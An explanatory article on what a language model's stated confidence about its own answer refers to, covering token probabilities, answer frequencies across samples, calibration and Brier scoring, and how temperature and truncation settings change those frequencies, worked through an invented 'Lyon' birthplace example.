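# What a language model's probability about its own next answer refers to

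## How a language model produces an answer and reports a probability

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to estimate what comes next in a piece of writing. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A user can ask such a program how sure it is of an answer it has just given, and it often replies with a figure such as "70%". This reply is a self-report, a probability that a model states in words or figures about its own answer.

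The probability a model reports for its answer could refer to several things. It could be the share of times the model would give the same answer if asked the question repeatedly. It could be a degree of belief that the answer is true. Or it could indicate what the model tends to do with the answer, such as keep to it when it could decline to answer. The difference matters in practice because users and automated agents see only the generated text and not the probabilities inside the network, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

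### From scores to text

A model's input and output consist of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The pieces may not be ones a reader would recognise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK" split as D/EEP/SEE/K.

Given the tokens so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so that a token i with score uᵢ gets

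pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These are token probabilities, which the network assigns to each possible next piece of text before one is selected.

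Choosing a token is a separate step from computing the probabilities. The program usually samples, which means it draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, though it could always take the most probable one. In an example from Keeling and Street (2024), *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the question "Who directed Fight Club?" might yield "David" on the first draw. The program appends "David" to the question, feeds the longer text back into the network and draws again, perhaps getting "Fincher". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "David" had a probability of 0.8, and "Fincher" after "David" had 0.95, the full name would have a probability of 0.76. Decoding settings, which lie outside the network, can change the probabilities before each draw. The best known is temperature,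 and at temperature 1 the draw uses the token probabilities unchanged.

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, it can give different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The answer frequency is the share of repeated independent runs, under fixed conditions, in which a model gives a certain answer.

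The program draws the tokens of a self-report such as "70%" the same way it draws any others, and nothing in the procedure forces the figure to agree with a probability inside the network. The token "70" also has its own probability, which might be 0.2 or 0.9. That number measures how likely the model was to write "70", and it is easy to confuse with the reported 70%.

### Pretraining and training by reward

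What the token probabilities track depends on how developers trained the network. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a huge body of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Instruction tuning then applies the same loss to examples of requests with suitable responses. The target changes only in the last stage, where reinforcement learning or a similar method shifts the network towards responses that receive a reward because people preferred them or a checker marked them correct.

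The pretraining loss favours calibration, which is a match between probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. Kalai and colleagues borrow the standard example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other figure. They argue that pretraining favours a weak form of calibration. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescale all the model's probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 equals the model's total probability for those strings minus their share of the training text. If the two differ, training has missed a simple improvement, because some other value of s would lower the loss.

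This is calibration to text, however. A falsehood that the training text repeats often enough will get a high probability too.

A reward for correct answers instead pushes the model to give the most likely answer on every run. Suppose three candidate answers have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being right. A model that sampled them in those proportions would be right 38% of the time, and a model that always gave the first would be right 50% of the time. As the model learns to always give the first answer, its token probabilities stop reflecting the 50% chance that this answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that abstaining never improves the expected score under right-or-wrong grading.

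The evidence fits this account. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B, and found that the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version further trained on preferences. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but it was now too confident even in its wrong answers.

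### Three ways to get a probability out of a model

Researchers can ask a model for a probability, sample many answers and count how often each appears, or read the token probabilities. Keeling and Street illustrate all three with the question of who directed Fight Club. A model may write "75%" when asked how confident it is that Fincher directed the film. If it names Fincher in 95 of 100 independent runs, counting gives 95%. A researcher can also present "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and look up the probability of the token "True".

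Counting sampled answers requires deciding which ones are the same, and that choice affects the result. "Paris" and "It's Paris", for example, are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples per question and, outside mathematics, used another language model to group them. Different wordings also complicate reading token probabilities, because these express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observed in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even when their combined probability is high.

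The probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models and measured each answer's token probabilities in different contexts. The resulting score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. "Fincher" therefore has a separate token probability for each preceding text, rather than a single one to which a self-report could correspond.

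The three methods may not measure the same underlying quantity, although much research has assumed that they do, with different amounts of noise. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on five small models. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with signals from repeated sampling and from the network's internal activations. The correlation may be higher in larger models. The methods can also differ in quality. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that token probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, followed by repeated sampling and then stated percentages. Providers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, which leaves outsiders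 with the other two methods.

### Likely to be said and likely to be true

The question "How likely is your answer?" can mean how likely the model is to give the answer or how likely the answer is to be true. People asking a colleague this question nearly always mean the second, and most experiments use that meaning too. For instance, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", explaining that each class reflects the probability that the answer is correct.

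It is understandable to confuse how often a model gives an answer with how likely that answer is to be correct, because in some models the two numbers are nearly equal. Nakkiran and colleagues took the most common answer to each question and compared its frequency with its accuracy. The two matched closely in models that had only been pretrained and that answered directly. When the top answer made up 70% of the samples, it was right about 70% of the time. For such a model, one could estimate the chance that the top answer is correct by counting how often it appears in the samples.

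In other settings, a model may give an answer less often or more often than the answer's chance of being correct would warrant. When pretrained models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. In the other direction, *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a case where fifteen random samples and the model's top-choice answer all agree in meaning and are all wrong, so counting the samples gives a false answer a probability of 100%.

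*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows that the same model can move towards this second failure with no change to its weights. The Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that a user can switch on or off. In all ten comparisons, switching it on raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, that probability rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The model was wrong less often, but its remaining errors were more likely to repeat, and counting matching answers gives repeated errors higher confidence.

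### The Lyon case

In this invented example, the different readings of a model's probability give different numbers. Someone asks a model for the birthplace of an obscure engraver. Sampled at temperature 1, the model names Lyon in 60% of runs, Geneva in 30% and Turin in 10%. (If each city were a single token and the model answered at once, logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce these shares.) When asked for a probability, it reports 70% for Lyon. Across all the questions on which it reports 70%, half of its answers are right. When allowed to abstain, it keeps Lyon as its answer in 90% of runs.

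Whether 70% is too high or too low for the same model depends on what the number refers to. If it refers to how often the model answers Lyon, it is 10 points too high. If it refers to how likely the answer is to be true, judged by the model's record when it reports 70%, it is 20 points too high. If it is a forecast of whether the model will keep Lyon as its answer, it is 20 points too low.

The reported 70% exceeds the model's record by 20 points, which is a calibration failure in the usual sense, where the probability refers to whether the answer is true. This failure describes the whole group of answers given at 70% and doesn't establish whether the engraver was born in Lyon. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. If the model had reported 50% for every answer in the group, it would have been perfectly calibrated on that group while making the same number of mistakes.

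The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a price on each individual report. It is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. If Lyon is right, the report of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if Lyon is wrong, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Half the answers in the group are right, so the average score is 0.29. Reports of 0.5 would have averaged 0.25. When an event happens at rate q, a constant report of p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that no constant report can remove, and (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting the wrong rate, here 0.04. The penalty is zero only when p = q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true rate. This property makes the Brier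 score a proper scoring rule.

A calibration measure alone lacks this safeguard, because a model can look calibrated by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their small models. On 842 matched questions, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.037 versus 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 versus 0.147). The stated figures clustered near the average and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

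The formula works for any event that either happens or does not, so it can score the Lyon report on all three readings.

| Event that the 70% is about | Rate | Error of the report | Expected Brier score | Best possible with one fixed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model says Lyon | 60% | 10 points too high | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| An answer reported at 70% is true | 50% | 20 points too high | 0.29 | 0.25 |
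| The model stands by Lyon | 90% | 20 points too low | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The last row has the lowest score, although the report is as far off there as it is on truth. The score is lowest because standing by Lyon is the most predictable of the three events, so raw scores cannot show which reading is right. The penalties of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 make 70% look most like a frequency, but a reported figure can be close to a rate by accident.

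A developer who trains a model to report probabilities has to choose in advance which event the probability refers to, because the reward is calculated from whether that event occurs. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), the event was that the answer was correct. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfident of the small models compared, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated ones. Such training would move the Lyon model's reported 70% towards 50%. If the report reached 50% while the model still said Lyon in 60% of runs, it would match the probability that Lyon is correct. As an estimate of how often the model says Lyon, it would be 10 points too low, whereas 70% was 10 points too high.

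## The probability as a frequency over repeated samples

The 60% in the Lyon case is an answer frequency: over many runs, the model names Lyon six times out of ten. Four things determine this number, namely the network's weights, the full text that the network receives, the decoding settings, and a rule for deciding when differently worded texts give the same answer. Let w stand for the weights, x for the input text, d for the decoding settings and g for the rule, which takes a finished text y and returns the answer in it. The answer frequency of an answer a is then

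F(a) = P(g(Y) = a | w, x, d) = Σ P(y | w, x, d),

where Y is the text that a run produces and the sum covers every text y that the rule sorts under a. Strictly, then, F(a) is a probability, and the share of Lyon in an actual batch of runs is an estimate of it.

Besides the question, the input text x usually includes earlier turns of the conversation and any hidden instructions from the company that runs the chat program. Changing any part of x can change F.

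Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, picture the sum as a tree. Each node is a partial text, and each branch carries the probability of one next token. One gets F(Lyon) by multiplying the probabilities along each path that ends in a text naming Lyon, then adding the products. If the model reasons before it answers, these paths include every chain of reasoning that arrives at Lyon, so the answer frequency need not equal any single token probability.

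Adding up the whole tree is rarely practical. The OpenAI vocabulary that Herbold and Lemmerich cite has 199,997 tokens, which allows about 10⁵³ different texts of ten tokens. So researchers estimate F by running the model repeatedly and counting.

### Sorting texts into answers

Suppose the 60% for Lyon consists of three wordings. The model writes "Lyon" in 38% of runs, "in Lyon" in 14% and "probably Lyon" in 8%, and it never hedges when it names Geneva or Turin. The answer frequency then depends on the rule:

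| Sorting rule | Answer frequency of Lyon |
|---|---|
| Only the exact text "Lyon" counts | 38% |
| "Lyon" and "in Lyon" count | 52% |
| "Probably Lyon" counts as well | 60% |
| Hedged texts drop out of the total | 57% |

For the same model, the reported 70% is 32 points too high under the strictest rule and 10 points too high under the most generous. The strictest rule becomes useless for longer answers. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the model produces that exact sentence about once in a thousand runs, even if every run names Lyon.

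Herbold and Lemmerich use the term "hard clustering" for a rule that puts each text in exactly one group. They also describe soft clustering, which counts other texts in proportion to their similarity to the one of interest. An answer frequency needs a hard rule, because a soft rule produces an average resemblance, which one can't check by counting how often an event occurs. The right hard rule depends on the purpose. "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough" are the same answer to a question about the capital of Scotland, but different answers in a spelling test.

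Hedged texts are harder to handle. Keeling and Street discuss a one-word version of the problem, in which a model answers whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. One can add the token probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely", because all three affirm the claim. "Probably" can't simply be added to them, because how likely the model is to write the word is separate from how much confidence the word expresses. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one level of confidence.

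This is a serious objection to reading a model's beliefs off its token probabilities, but a much weaker one to counting answers. Whoever does the counting only has to decide whether "probably Lyon" counts as Lyon, and either decision gives the rate of a definite event. But readers can't tell from a bare "70%" which rule, if any, it assumes. If another language model sorts the answers, the frequency can also vary because that model samples its output too, and may sort the same text differently a second time.

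### How many runs it takes

If k of n independent runs name Lyon, the estimate of its answer frequency is k/n. The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a true answer frequency of 60%, it takes these values:

| Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 21.9 points |
| 50 | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points |

Five runs are far too few for this purpose. In about 32% of such batches, Lyon would come up at most twice, and an observer might conclude that the model usually gives another answer. With 50 runs, around 95% of estimates would lie between 46% and 74%, which includes the reported 70%. With 1,000 runs, that range narrows to between 57% and 63%, enough to show that 70% is too high as a frequency. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

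Since p is unknown, people usually substitute the estimate k/n into the formula. This fails when all the runs agree, because the formula then gives an error of zero. A model that gives an answer 82% of the time would still give it in 15 out of 15 runs about 5% of the time. Likewise, a batch of 50 runs will usually miss an answer that the model gives once in a thousand runs.

Another error comes from choosing the answer after seeing the counts. Many experiments take whichever answer came up most often and use its share as the model's confidence. This share tends to be too high, because an answer is more likely to be chosen when it happens to come up more often than its true frequency. In the Lyon case, the most frequent answer in a batch of five runs has an average share of 66%, although even the most common answer overall has a true frequency of 60%.

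The formula also assumes the runs are independent. Asking the same question ten times in one conversation violates this, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

### Actual and hypothetical frequencies

Finite frequentism, the simplest frequency theory of probability, identifies a probability with a share of actual trials. The philosopher Alan Hájek (1996) gave fifteen arguments against it in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, and several apply to the Lyon model. Under this view, if nobody has ever asked the model about the engraver, there is no share, and so no probability that it would say Lyon. If somebody has asked once, the probability is 0% or 100%. After seven runs it cannot be 60%, because no whole number of runs out of seven makes 60%.

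Finite frequentism also makes the standard error meaningless. If the probability were the share of Lyon answers in the runs that took place, five runs would measure it exactly, and there would be no separate true value from which the estimate could differ.

The training text, from which the network learned its probabilities, is another source of actual frequencies. But the question about the engraver may never have occurred there. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that raw frequencies in a corpus give probability zero to any text that is not in it. Developers train a network so that it can extend what it learned to new text. The 60% comes from that extension and need not match any frequency in the corpus.

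A frequentist can instead say that 60% is the share Lyon would approach if the runs went on forever. Hájek also argues against this version, in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*. One difficulty is that nothing determines which infinite sequence would occur. The model could answer Geneva every time, even though that sequence has probability zero. The law of large numbers guarantees only that the share converges to 60% with probability 1, which already uses the notion of probability that the limit was supposed to define.

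The limit also depends on the order of the runs. Suppose Lyon's share approaches 60% in an infinite sequence of answers. If the same answers are rearranged so that nine others come before each Lyon, the share approaches 10%. For coin tosses, the order in time is a natural choice, but when a company runs thousands of copies of a model in parallel, no order is equally natural.

*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, a later response to Hájek, defends a more modest role for such limits, as its title indicates. Using 60% as shorthand for "about 600 in a thousand runs" seems harmless, but it doesn't explain why the count should keep coming out near 600.

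A user who asks how likely the next answer is to be Lyon is asking about a single event. Richard von Mises, the mathematician who gave the frequency theory its classic form, held that a phrase like "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person. By the same standard, the user's question has no meaning unless we replace it with one about a long series of runs.

### The chance behind each run

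Anyone who has a language model's weights can compute the chances at each step, unlike with a coin or a person. Aboulalaâ describes how a program turns these chances into text. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then draws a random number from the interval and picks the token whose piece contains that number. If the three cities are single tokens, Lyon might have the piece from 0 to 0.6, Geneva the piece from 0.6 to 0.9, and Turin the rest. A draw of 0.73 would then give Geneva.

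Everything the network has learned is in the lengths of the pieces, which it computes before the draw. The drawn number carries no information about engravers or language. Because the program makes a fresh, independent draw at each step, it produces each whole text with exactly the probability that the formula for F uses in its sum. On this account, two runs with the same prompt differ because they are independent simulations of one process. Any reasoning the model writes out may differ between runs for the same reason.

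Programs can also draw a token by adding random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. Every token has the same chance as before, so the 60% doesn't depend on which method the program uses. The same stream of random numbers may produce a different text, however.

Researchers can also repeat a model's run more exactly than most experiments. People remember having heard a question before, and a coin wears down slightly with every toss. A model's stored weights don't change when it answers, so a new run can start from the same state. If a company replaces the model behind a product's name, the new runs don't repeat the old ones, because they come from a different network.

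All this favours a propensity account, on which a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a given outcome. Karl Popper proposed such an account in the 1950s, partly so that single events could have probabilities. On this view, the next run has a 60% chance of giving Lyon even if no other run follows. The possible answers to a question nobody has asked also have probabilities, because the weights, the prompt and the settings already determine what the network would compute.

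The strongest reason to prefer propensities here is that they explain the frequencies. Hájek argued against finite frequentism that people posit chances to explain why frequencies are stable, and a frequency cannot explain itself. In the Lyon model, the length of Lyon's piece of the interval, 0.6, fully explains why the count stays near 600 in a thousand. The piece would have that length even if someone stopped the program before the first draw. Since a known computation produces these frequencies, critics' common complaint that "propensity" is only a name for whatever unknown thing produces them has little force here.

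The tendency belongs to the whole set-up, because changing the temperature can alter it even when the network's weights stay the same. It is a tendency to *say* Lyon, not a chance that Lyon is *true*, since the engraver's birthplace is a settled fact, however poor the evidence about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates the general point with a proposed law of nature, which may be improbable on present evidence even though its objective chance of being true is 1.

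The random numbers are usually not truly random. A program generates them by a fixed rule from a starting number, the seed. Given the seed, the next answer is already determined, so the chance of Lyon is either 0 or 1. F can therefore be 60% only if the conditions don't specify the seed.

Leaving out the seed is reasonable because it has no connection with the question, the network has no access to it, and a good generator gives Lyon in about 60% of runs across different seeds. A philosopher who thinks that real chances require an undetermined world could still object to the word "chance". But that objection doesn't change the number, and it doesn't help a frequentist, because the lengths of the pieces still explain the shares.

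### Which prompts count as the same question

The difficulty with the seed is an example of the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. Every person or event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in them differ. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one death rate as a 50-year-old, a higher one as a smoker and a lower one as a runner. Hans Reichenbach, who defended the frequency theory, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This soon becomes difficult with people, because a narrow enough class contains hardly anyone.

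That problem largely doesn't arise for a language model. The narrowest useful class contains the runs with the same weights, settings and input tokens, and anyone able to run the model can add as many more runs as they like. Once the chance for the exact input is known, results from other prompts don't improve the prediction of the next run. Even an input that occurs only once in practice has a definite chance. For example, a chat program that puts today's date in its hidden instructions gives the network a slightly different input every day, but each input has its own F.

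It remains unclear which input, or which group of inputs, a self-report is about. Keeling and Street observe that models give different output probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same. They are again criticizing the attempt to infer beliefs, where the choice of wording is arbitrary. Each wording has a well-defined frequency, but a user who asks "How likely are you to say Lyon?" probably doesn't have one exact input string in mind.

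Herbold and Lemmerich deal with this by treating the prompt as random too. Someone who wants to know the capital of Scotland might type a full question or just "capital scotland", without giving the choice any thought. If q(x) is the probability that a person with a given aim types prompt x, the answer frequency for the aim as a whole is

F̄(a) = Σ q(x) · P(g(Y) = a | w, x, d),

where the sum covers all the prompts the person might type. This is a sound definition, but q describes users, and neither the weights nor the decoding settings determine it.

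The choice of q can decide whether a self-report looks accurate. Suppose the 60% frequency for Lyon is for the prompt "Where was the engraver born?", while "What is the engraver's birthplace?" gives 45% and "engraver birthplace" gives 75%. If 20% of users type the first, 10% the second and 70% the third, the overall frequency is 69%. The reported 70% is 10 points too high for the prompt the user typed, but only 1 point too high across all users.

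The word "next" is ambiguous in a similar way, because the next answer could come in the same conversation or a new one. If the user repeats the question in the same conversation, the input includes the model's earlier answer, and the chance of Lyon might be 97%. In a new conversation, the input doesn't include that answer, and the chance would be 60% again.

A user can remove much of the ambiguity by asking, "If I put this exact question to you in 100 new conversations, in how many would you name Lyon, counting hedged answers?" This wording specifies the input and the rule for sorting answers, and it makes clear that the number is about what the model would say. It leaves out the decoding settings, which the user may not know and the model may be unable to observe.

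## How temperature and other decoding settings change the frequency

The Lyon model answers "Lyon" in 60% of runs when its program samples at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens. With other decoding settings, the same network could give that answer to the same question in about half of its runs, or in all of them.

### Temperature and truncation in the Lyon case

Temperature is a number T by which the program divides every logit before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token i with logit uᵢ then has the probability

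pᵢ(T) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T).

The logits for Lyon, Geneva and Turin were 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At T = 0.5 they become 3.58, 2.20 and 0, which gives Lyon a probability of 78%. Raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result: 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.36/0.46 = 0.78. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities moves closer to 1 as the temperature rises, so Lyon is four times as likely as Geneva at T = 0.5, twice as likely at T = 1, and only 1.4 times as likely at T = 2.

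As T approaches 0, Lyon's probability approaches 100%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead pick the token with the highest logit every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Truncation settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With a top-p threshold of 80%, Lyon (60%) and Geneva (30%) both remain, and Lyon's probability rises to 0.6/0.9 = 67%. With a threshold of 50%, only Lyon remains.

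| Settings | Lyon | Geneva | Turin |
|---|---|---|---|
| T approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| T = 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| T = 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| T = 1, top 80% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| T = 1, top 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under top-p sampling, Lyon's share changes in jumps as the threshold rises. Every threshold between 60% and 90% gives Lyon 67%. Repeated runs also can't measure the probability of an answer that truncation removes. At a threshold of 80%, Turin never appears, even though the network gives it a probability of 10%.

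The row for T = 2 assumes that the three cities are the only possible tokens. A real vocabulary may have 200,000 tokens, and a high temperature raises the probability of all the unlikely ones. If the other tokens equally shared 0.1% of the probability at T = 1, they would have about 90% between them at T = 2, and Lyon would drop to 5%. A real network spreads the leftover probability less evenly, which makes the effect smaller, but this effect is why text becomes incoherent at high temperatures and why people combine temperature with truncation.

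The order of the two steps matters. If the program first cuts the list to the top 95% and then applies T = 2, only the cities remain and Lyon gets 47%. If it applies the temperature first, most of the nonsense remains too and Lyon stays at about 5%.

The model's reported 70% is 10 points above the answer's actual frequency at T = 1 and 8 points below it at T = 0.5. The two would match at a temperature of about 0.68. Herbold and Lemmerich write that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. This is a fair description for answer frequencies, although temperature doesn't change the model's weights.

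### When the answer takes several steps

The 78% also depends on each city being a single token. Suppose again that Lyon's 60% is split among three wordings, which start with "Lyon" (38%), "in" (14%) and "probably" (8%). Temperature acts on each token separately, even when several lead to the same answer, so at T = 0.5 the combined share of the three wordings is 63%. If they had been equally common, at 20% each, Geneva would have been the most likely first token at 30%. Greedy decoding would then answer Geneva every time, although at T = 1 the model answers Lyon twice as often.

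This effect can be larger when a model reasons before answering, because many different chains of thought can end in the same answer. For example, at T = 1 a model might begin with step R1 in 60% of runs and step R2 in the other 40%. After R1, it answers A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time. After R2, it always answers A. The overall frequency of A is therefore 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 = 67%.

| Temperature | Runs that start with R1 | A after R1 | A overall |
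|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 47% | 71% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 31% | 42% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes more runs take R1, the more likely first step, and makes a larger share of those runs end in B, the more likely answer after R1. Below a temperature of about one third, A is no longer the majority answer. Someone who runs the model once with greedy decoding to find out how it would answer gets B, which the model gives in only a third of runs at T = 1.

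Decoding at a low temperature can favour a complete text that is not the likeliest one. In the example, "R2, then A" is the likeliest text at 40%, ahead of "R1, then B" (33%) and "R1, then A" (27%), yet greedy decoding never produces it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that low-temperature sampling differs from sharpening whole texts, which means raising the probability of each complete text to a power and rescaling. The paper calls it a common misconception that a low temperature favours the likeliest complete texts.

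The proof compares the weights that the two methods give to a first step. At T = 0.5, low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities of the texts that begin with R1 and squares the sum, which gives (0.27 + 0.33)² = 0.36, compared with 0.16 for R2. Squaring the probability of each complete text before adding gives R1 a weight of only 0.27² + 0.33² = 0.18. This raises the probability of A slightly, from 67% to 68%, and using the fourth power raises it to 72%. Sampling at the corresponding temperatures, 0.5 and 0.25, lowers the probability of A to 59% and 42%.

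*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper that shares its main title with Karan and Du's, shows that lowering the temperature and raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power can produce almost entirely different texts, even when each text has only two tokens. For example, suppose that R1 leads to a thousand equally likely second tokens and R2 to just one. At T = 0.1, about 98% of runs start with R1. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to the tenth power instead makes nearly every run start with R2, because each individual text that starts with R1 is very improbable.

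How often a model gives an answer at one temperature is a poor guide to how often it gives that answer at another. For a single-token answer, one can calculate the new frequency from the token probabilities. For a model that reasons before answering, one usually has to run it again at the new temperature and count the answers.

### The argument for temperature 1

Keeling and Street see these settings as a problem for inferring a model's credences, or degrees of belief, from its answers. They argue that if a model has credences, its weights encode them, but the spread of its answers also depends on the temperature and truncation that a user picks. By setting top-p close to 0, the user can get nearly identical answers from a network that spreads its probability over several. The consistency would reflect the user's choice and reveal little about the model. They add that the same worry applies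 to the percentages a model states, since the program samples those too.

The paper answers its own objection by looking for settings that are not arbitrary. It suggests the temperature that developers used in training, typically 1, and a top-p threshold of 1, which truncates nothing. At these settings, the program draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the network learned.

Temperature 1 is special because the pretraining loss used the probabilities at that temperature. For a network with only pretraining, those probabilities are therefore its estimate of how a given text would continue. The number 1 itself is arbitrary. If an engineer changed the network's last layer to double every logit and then set the temperature to 2, the program would produce every text with the same probability as the original network at temperature 1.

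Training by reward removes much of this justification. A reward for correct answers favours always giving the most likely answer, as in the earlier example of three candidate answers. The probabilities at T = 1 then describe behaviour that earned reward, and are no longer an estimate of how a text would continue. Karan and Du review studies in which models' outputs became less diverse after reinforcement learning and their reasoning clustered in texts to which the original model already gave high probability. Researchers still disagree about whether such training only sharpens the original distribution. Karan and Du's own results support the view that it does. Their method sharpens the distribution over whole texts without further training, and it nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and in some cases beat it on other tasks.

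Suppose that reward training squared and rescaled the Lyon model's probabilities. At T = 1 it would now name Lyon in 78% of runs, as the old model did at T = 0.5. Using the training temperature doesn't settle whether 60% or 78% is the undistorted figure, because both stages of training may have used T = 1. Setting the new model's temperature to 2 would recover the old 60%, but this works only for single-token answers. In the reasoning example, if reward training squared the probabilities of whole texts, setting T = 2 afterwards would give A 72% instead of its original 67%.

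The proposal is a reasonable convention because it identifies the one setting at which the weights alone determine the distribution, and researchers who all use it can compare their results. It is a much weaker way to infer credences, especially for models with heavy reward training. Keeling and Street admit that even after removing the distortions, they have no positive reason to think that the spread of answers signals a credence. An answer frequency avoids this problem because it describes the whole set-up, including the temperature.

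Many users of recent models cannot choose the temperature, although Keeling and Street assumed in 2024 that users do. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested 205 models and found 33 with no temperature control. Of these, 27 were OpenAI models that rejected the setting. Five were Anthropic models, from Opus 4.7 onward, that either rejected the setting or accepted it and ignored it. The other was a Google model that also ignored it. Another 25 models did not accept a seed. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

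In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 quotes the error message: "Only the default (1) value is supported." Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as an exception that accepts temperature and top-p when the user turns reasoning off. Keeling and Street also favour a temperature of 1, but here the value is fixed for reasoning models, the kind that reinforcement learning has shaped most. When a model ignores the setting without returning an error, a researcher who asks for T = 0 may be recording random draws unknowingly.

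### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding often produces different texts from the same input, even though it involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, a thousand times at temperature 0. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

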